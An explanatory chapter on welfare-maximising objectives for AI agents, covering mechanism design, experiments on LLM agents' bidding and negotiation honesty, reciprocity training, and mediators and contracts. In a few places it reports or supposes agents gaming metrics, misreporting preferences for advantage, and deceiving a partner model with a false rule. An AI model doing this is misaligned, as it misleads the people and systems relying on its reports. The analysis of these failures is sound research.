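A penalty or a limit covers only the harms that somebody thought to specify. An objective that counts everyone's whole payoff covers more, but its designer must decide how to combine the payoffs and how to find out what they are. Other agents may exploit an agent that pursues such an objective, and principals may prefer not to give their agents one.

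### Comparing one person's payoff with another's

Suppose a planner must choose one of three outcomes for two people, A and B.

| A's payoff, B's payoff | Sum | Product | Smallest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 1 | **13** | 12 | 1 |
| 8, 4 | 12 | **32** | 4 |
| 5, 5 | 10 | 25 | **5** |

Maximizing the sum of the payoffs leads to the first outcome, maximizing their product leads to the second, and maximizing the minimum leads to the third. The facts are the same in each case, so the rules differ only in how they compare A's payoff with B's.

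Adding payoffs treats a unit of payoff as worth the same whoever receives it. In a move from (8, 4) to (12, 1), A gains 4 and B loses 3, so the sum rises even though A was already better off. The product depends on proportional changes instead. The same move raises A's payoff by half but cuts B's by three quarters, so the product falls. Using the minimum assumes that the planner can compare payoff levels, so that A with 5 is exactly as well off as B with 5. Gains to anyone already ahead don't raise the minimum, so a planner maximizing it would choose (5, 5) over (1,000, 4).

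These assumptions matter because payoffs have no natural unit. If we measure B's payoffs in units half as large, the outcomes become (12, 2), (8, 8) and (5, 10). Each outcome is as good for B as before, but the second now has the highest sum and the highest minimum. It still has the highest product, because doubling B's numbers doubles every product.

The product doesn't require a common unit, but each person's gain has to be measured from a starting point, usually what they would get without an agreement. If B had another offer worth 3, its gains from the three outcomes would be −2, 1 and 2. B would refuse the first outcome, and the other two would have products of 8 and 10, so the planner would pick (5, 5). Maximising the product therefore favours people with good alternatives, which the timber supplier didn't have.

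The sum is easier to defend when the payoffs are money and A can compensate B. Starting from (12, 1), A could pay B 3.5, leaving them with 8.5 and 4.5, which both would prefer to (8, 4). But A has to make the payment, and some payoffs can't be transferred. *CoopEval* gives the example of an item that would be worth less to anyone else because its owner is emotionally attached to it.

Even without compensation, none of the three rules ranks an outcome higher when it is worse for everybody. A planner that counts only its principal's payoff still makes the comparison, because it gives everyone else a weight of zero, and disagreement about the right weights is a poor argument for choosing zero.

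### Paying people to tell the truth

A planner usually has to ask people what an outcome is worth to them. Suppose a delivery slot is worth 9 to one firm and 6 to another, and the planner gives it to whichever firm reports the higher value. If reports cost nothing, the second firm can claim 20 and take the slot, which lowers total welfare from 9 to 6. The first firm has the same reason to exaggerate, so the reports soon become useless.

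A planner can correct for exaggeration if it knows how much to expect. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), eight language models advised a recipient whose interests differed from theirs by a fixed amount. By default, the models reported the truth plus that amount, so a recipient who knew their bias could subtract it. But planners rarely know each party's bias. Being vague also gave the models no advantage in this experiment, so we can't tell what they would do if it did.

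Another approach is to make honesty the best strategy. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's reports or actions into an outcome, and possibly payments. It is strategy-proof, or truthful, if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If three bidders value an item at 40, 65 and 90 and bid honestly, the third wins and pays 65, for a gain of 25. Bidding 70 would not lower the price, and bidding 60 would lose the item. The second bidder could win by bidding 95, but would pay 90 for something it values at 65.

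The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this to other group decisions. The planner picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each party for any loss that its report causes the others. The clause on night deliveries is worth 1 to each of two firms and −5 to their neighbour. The total is −3, so the planner rejects the clause. Without the neighbour's report, the firms would gain 2, so the neighbour pays 2. Claiming a loss of 50 would change neither the decision nor the charge. If the neighbour's real loss were only 1.5, exaggerating could still stop the deliveries, but the neighbour would pay 2 to avoid losing 1.5.

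Many people would think it unfair to charge the neighbour for a quiet night. The planner could create the same incentive by paying the neighbour 2 if the deliveries go ahead, but somebody would have to supply the money. A mechanism can get people to report truthfully what each option is worth to them without settling what they were entitled to. VCG also maximises the sum of payoffs measured in money, so it assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to everyone.

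Without payments, truthful mechanisms are much harder to find. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if there are at least three possible outcomes and people may rank them in any order, every truthful rule lets one person dictate the result. Truthful rules without payments exist for narrower problems, such as matching students to schools when each student cares only about which school they get.

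The same concern applies to training AI systems on people's stated preferences. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) notes that earlier work has largely assumed honest feedback, and uses the VCG mechanism to encourage it.

### Do the guarantees survive with language models?

Proving that honesty is the best strategy helps only if the parties follow that strategy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to test whether AI agents do so when they communicate through Agent2Agent, a Google standard. The standard covers how agents find each other and exchange messages, but not whether the resulting deals are efficient or honest.

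They propose writing the rules of an auction or negotiation into the message format, so that, for example, a bidder must commit to a sealed bid before anyone reveals one. A separate program would then check every message, block those that break a rule and flag suspicious ones, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the previous one. They also propose testing agents on tasks with a known best outcome, and measuring honesty separately from efficiency.

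The auction test showed why the last step matters. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two Llama models, and the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid its value of 90 every time. With Llama 3.1 8B, the winner did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. These errors were harmless because the next bidder valued the item at only 65. A bid of 75 would have lost if that bidder had valued the item at 85.

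The inaccurate bids gained the bidder nothing, so they look more like mistakes than manipulation. The evidence is also limited to two models in one simple auction. In a bargaining task, checking messages made the results more consistent but hardly more efficient. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that the checker can't catch manipulative messages written in ordinary language if they follow the format.

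*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) provides stronger evidence from four older models. In second-price auctions with values between $0 and $49, all four bid too little on average, by between $0.50 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and $5.30 (Gemma 3 27B). Their most common plan was to bid just below their value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but in a second-price auction the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidding lower doesn't increase the profit from winning.

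Changing the format corrected most of this. In an ascending auction, where the price rises step by step and each bidder only has to decide whether to stay in, the average shortfall dropped to between $0.10 and $1.20, although the rule for who wins and what they pay was the same. When Zhu and colleagues told models in a school-matching task that a rejection only moves an application to the next choice, errors in their rankings also fell, from 4.2% to 0.2%. But asking models to think about their opponents' behaviour made their bids worse. More capable models were already close to truthful, so they had little to gain from such help.

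Models may also lie when a mechanism rewards it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested the Boston mechanism, in which applicants rejected by their first choice may find their second choice already full. Agents that misreported their preferences got better matches at the expense of others. Under two strategy-proof mechanisms, the agents mostly told the truth.

### Improving the reading instead of the lives

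A truthful mechanism gives people a reason to report honestly, but it doesn't stop the planner from influencing what they report. Suppose a firm scores its customer-service agent on the average satisfaction of customers who answer a survey. The agent could raise its score by solving more problems, but also by sending the survey only to customers whose problems were easy, or by persuading customers that slow service is normal. All the answers would be honest, but the last two methods wouldn't help anyone.

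Measured welfare is therefore another proxy, and optimising it can cause a Goodhart effect, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulated recommender, which changed its users' tastes.

The firm can reduce this problem by having someone other than the agent choose whom to survey, and by comparing the answers with something the agent can't influence as easily, such as whether customers have to call again about the same fault. Neither step helps if the agent changes what people want. In that case, the firm needs a view on which changes in people's preferences are acceptable, and no survey taken after the change can provide it.

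### Cooperating only with cooperators

Even with perfect measurements, an agent that always serves the common good is easy to exploit, as the players who disarmed in Welfare Diplomacy found. The usual remedy is conditional cooperation, as in tit-for-tat. Withholding cooperation from a defector may still serve the general welfare if this gives the defector a reason to change.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models to do this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. In one of their games, Trust-and-Split, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to take. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion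 to their claims. The game then reveals the hands and proposals. The players earn the most in total if they are honest about their hands and always give all the coins to the player with the winning hand.

Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards each agent for its own payoff, produced greedy agents in all three games and every model family they tried. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins. Agents trained on the sum of both payoffs cooperated almost perfectly with each other but were easy to exploit.

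The third method, Advantage Alignment, changes which actions the training reinforces. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to the agent's own advantage, *A*₁. Advantage Alignment reinforces it according to

*A*₁ + *βγ* × *A*₂ × (the agent's recent advantages)

where *A*₂ is the partner's advantage, *β* sets the strength of the extra term and *γ* is the discount factor. The recent advantages are a total that gives older rounds less weight.

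Suppose a generous move lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, and *βγ* is 0.5. If the agent's recent advantages add up to 1, the move scores −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 1 = 0.5, so training encourages it. If they add up to −1, the move scores −2.5, so training discourages it. The agent learns to be generous after being treated well and to hold back after being treated badly.

The table gives the average payoff per round in Trust-and-Split for the agent named in each row. The averages cover eight training runs, and all the agents started from the same small model, Qwen-2.5-7B.

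| Agent | Against a sum-trained agent | Against a reciprocal agent | Against a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-trained | 49.9 | 37.1 | 17.5 |
| Reciprocal (Advantage Alignment) | 44.9 | 41.6 | 26.2 |
| Greedy | 50.6 | 30.0 | 27.5 |

The reciprocal agents lost much less to greedy opponents than the sum-trained agents did, but earned about a sixth less when each group played among themselves. They also took advantage of the sum-trained agents, earning 44.9 to their 37.1. This is not very surprising, because the method rewards generosity depending on how the agent itself has fared and gives the partner's welfare no fixed value.

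Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to maximise their own payoff against a fixed opponent. The new agents learned to cooperate with a reciprocal agent, but they learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort. One tactic was to claim that scissors beats rock, which the larger model accepted.

The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour, and when Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down. Training also requires information about how well the partner is doing, though the finished agent doesn't need it. All the games had only two players.

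### One player who departs from the rule

Conditional cooperation requires an agent to notice what others do. But Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, study groups in which each agent sees only its own actions and payoffs. They give the example of a wind farm, where each turbine slows the wind for those behind it and the engineer wants to maximize total power.

A known algorithm solves this problem if everyone follows it. Each player is either content or discontent. A content player nearly always repeats its usual action, but it usually becomes discontent if its payoff changes. A discontent player tries actions at random and is more likely to settle on one that gives it a high payoff. The group keeps the same actions only when everyone is content, which is most likely when the sum of their payoffs is highest. In the long run, the group therefore spends nearly all its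 time at the outcome with the highest sum, provided that every subset of players can affect the payoff of someone outside that subset.

Shah and Marden prove that a single player who doesn't follow the algorithm can prevent this. If one player acts at random, the others never settle. A player that always takes the same action can also lower the total payoff, even if that action is part of the best joint outcome. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.5, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 0.8 while its partner gets nothing. If one player always cooperates, the other, still following the algorithm, learns to defect, and the total falls from 1.0 to 0.8. The algorithm normally prevents this because an exploited player becomes discontent and changes its action, but a player that always cooperates never changes.

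A selfish player can do better still by changing one setting in the algorithm so that its own payoff counts double. Mutual cooperation then scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, while defecting alone scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the group settles on letting it defect. This is the problem of units again, except that a player changes the units for its own benefit.

Shah and Marden prove that if an algorithm always leads the group to the highest total payoff, then in some game a player can gain by departing from it. The player only has to run the same algorithm on distorted versions of its own payoffs, and the others can't detect this because they can't see the real ones.

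The theorem proves that some game rewards deviation, not that most do, so it doesn't imply that every group will break down. It also applies to players who know nothing about each other, whereas the agents that Piche and colleagues trained could see their partner's past proposals and respond to them. Shah and Marden suggest that communication or coordination could make groups more robust, though they don't test this.

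### Choosing an agent is also a game

Principals may not want to use a welfare-minded agent. Suppose two firms each choose either a sum-trained or a greedy agent for Trust-and-Split, and each firm wants only its own payoff. The greedy agent is better whatever the other firm chooses, since it earns 50.6 instead of 49.9 against a sum-trained agent and 27.5 instead of 17.5 against a greedy one. The choice of agent is therefore another Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both firms choose greedy agents and earn 27.5 each, although they could have earned 49.9 each with sum-trained agents.

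Reciprocal agents change the firms' incentives. Against a reciprocal agent, another reciprocal agent earns 41.6 and a greedy one only 30.0, so if both firms use reciprocal agents, neither gains by switching. Neither gains by switching if both use greedy agents either, but a firm that switches alone loses only 1.3. It may accept that risk if it thinks the other might follow. The averages vary enough between training runs that these small differences could easily change.

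Madmon and Tennenholtz analyse such choices in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (2025). In their made-up example, two parties bargain over a contract through agents. Each party chooses between a strong, expensive model and a cheap one, and the second party can also add a tool that looks up market prices.

| Choice of agents | First party | Second party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
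| Cheap models, with the tool (equilibrium) | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Strong models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models, no tool (equilibrium if the tool is banned) | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Both parties would prefer the second row to the first, but each gains by moving away from the second. If the platform bans the tool, they end up in the third row, which has the highest total. The second party loses 0.05, though, so the ban is not a Pareto improvement unless the first party shares some of its 0.72 gain. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that a mediator could require that nobody loses.

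### Mediators, contracts and commitments

A mediator can work without banning anything. In one version, it offers to play for anyone who delegates to it, and announces in advance that it will cooperate if both players delegate and defect otherwise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, two players who delegate get 3 each. If one refuses and defects, the mediator defects too, and both get 1. A player who delegates never does worse than it would by defecting on its own, so even a selfish principal has a reason to delegate.

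Contracts can have the same effect by changing the payoffs. If both players agree that a defector must pay the other 3, defecting against a cooperator earns 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating is then also the better reply to a defector, because the cooperator receives the payment of 3.

A mediator can sometimes change what agents do by promising a payment it never has to make. Madmon and Tennenholtz describe two firms whose agents must use the same message format to understand each other. If both use plain language, the first firm gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both use a structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If the formats don't match, each loses 2. The mediator promises the first firm a bonus of 6 if it chooses plain language and the second doesn't. Plain language is then the first firm's best choice whatever the second firm does,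 so the second firm chooses it too and the mediator pays nothing. The mediator can avoid paying only if the outcome it wants is already an equilibrium. To get mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma with bonuses alone, it would have to pay the bonuses.

CoopEval tested several of these ideas on six language models in four social dilemmas, with every model told to maximise its own points. The models proposed and voted on the terms for mediators and contracts. CoopEval then simulated users who gradually switch to the models that earn more. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

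| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

When no arrangement was in place, competition for users removed the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, and made everyone worse off. Adding an arrangement made the same competition favour models that could cooperate. This is the best reply to the worry about adoption, because it doesn't require any principal to want an agent that plans for welfare.

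Reputation worked much less well. When the models met a new partner each round and could see that partner's record, they reached only 0.32, and more detailed records lowered this to 0.23. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

The users here are simulated and choose among six models based on points, so we don't know whether real buyers would behave the same way. *CoopEval* also proves that universal defection remains an equilibrium under each arrangement, and Cobben and colleagues found only a small benefit from contracts described in a prompt. The details of an arrangement, and whether the agents understand it, seem to matter a great deal.

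Outside a simulation, somebody also has to enforce the arrangement. A trading platform can restrict the tools that agents use or charge for certain actions, but Madmon and Tennenholtz note that open-source and decentralised systems often have no authority to do this. A firm could instead publicly commit to using a cooperative agent if its rivals do the same, but the firms would need a way to check each other's agents. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that replacing the model behind an agent could change how it bargains without its counterparts seeing any sign of the change.

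A mediator's welfare objective can also leave out people it affects. If a mediator offers to set two sellers' prices to maximise their combined profit, neither has a reason to refuse, and their customers pay the monopoly price. Madmon and Tennenholtz propose including outsiders as players when an arrangement significantly affects them. The sellers have no reason to ask for that, so the platform or the law would have to require it.
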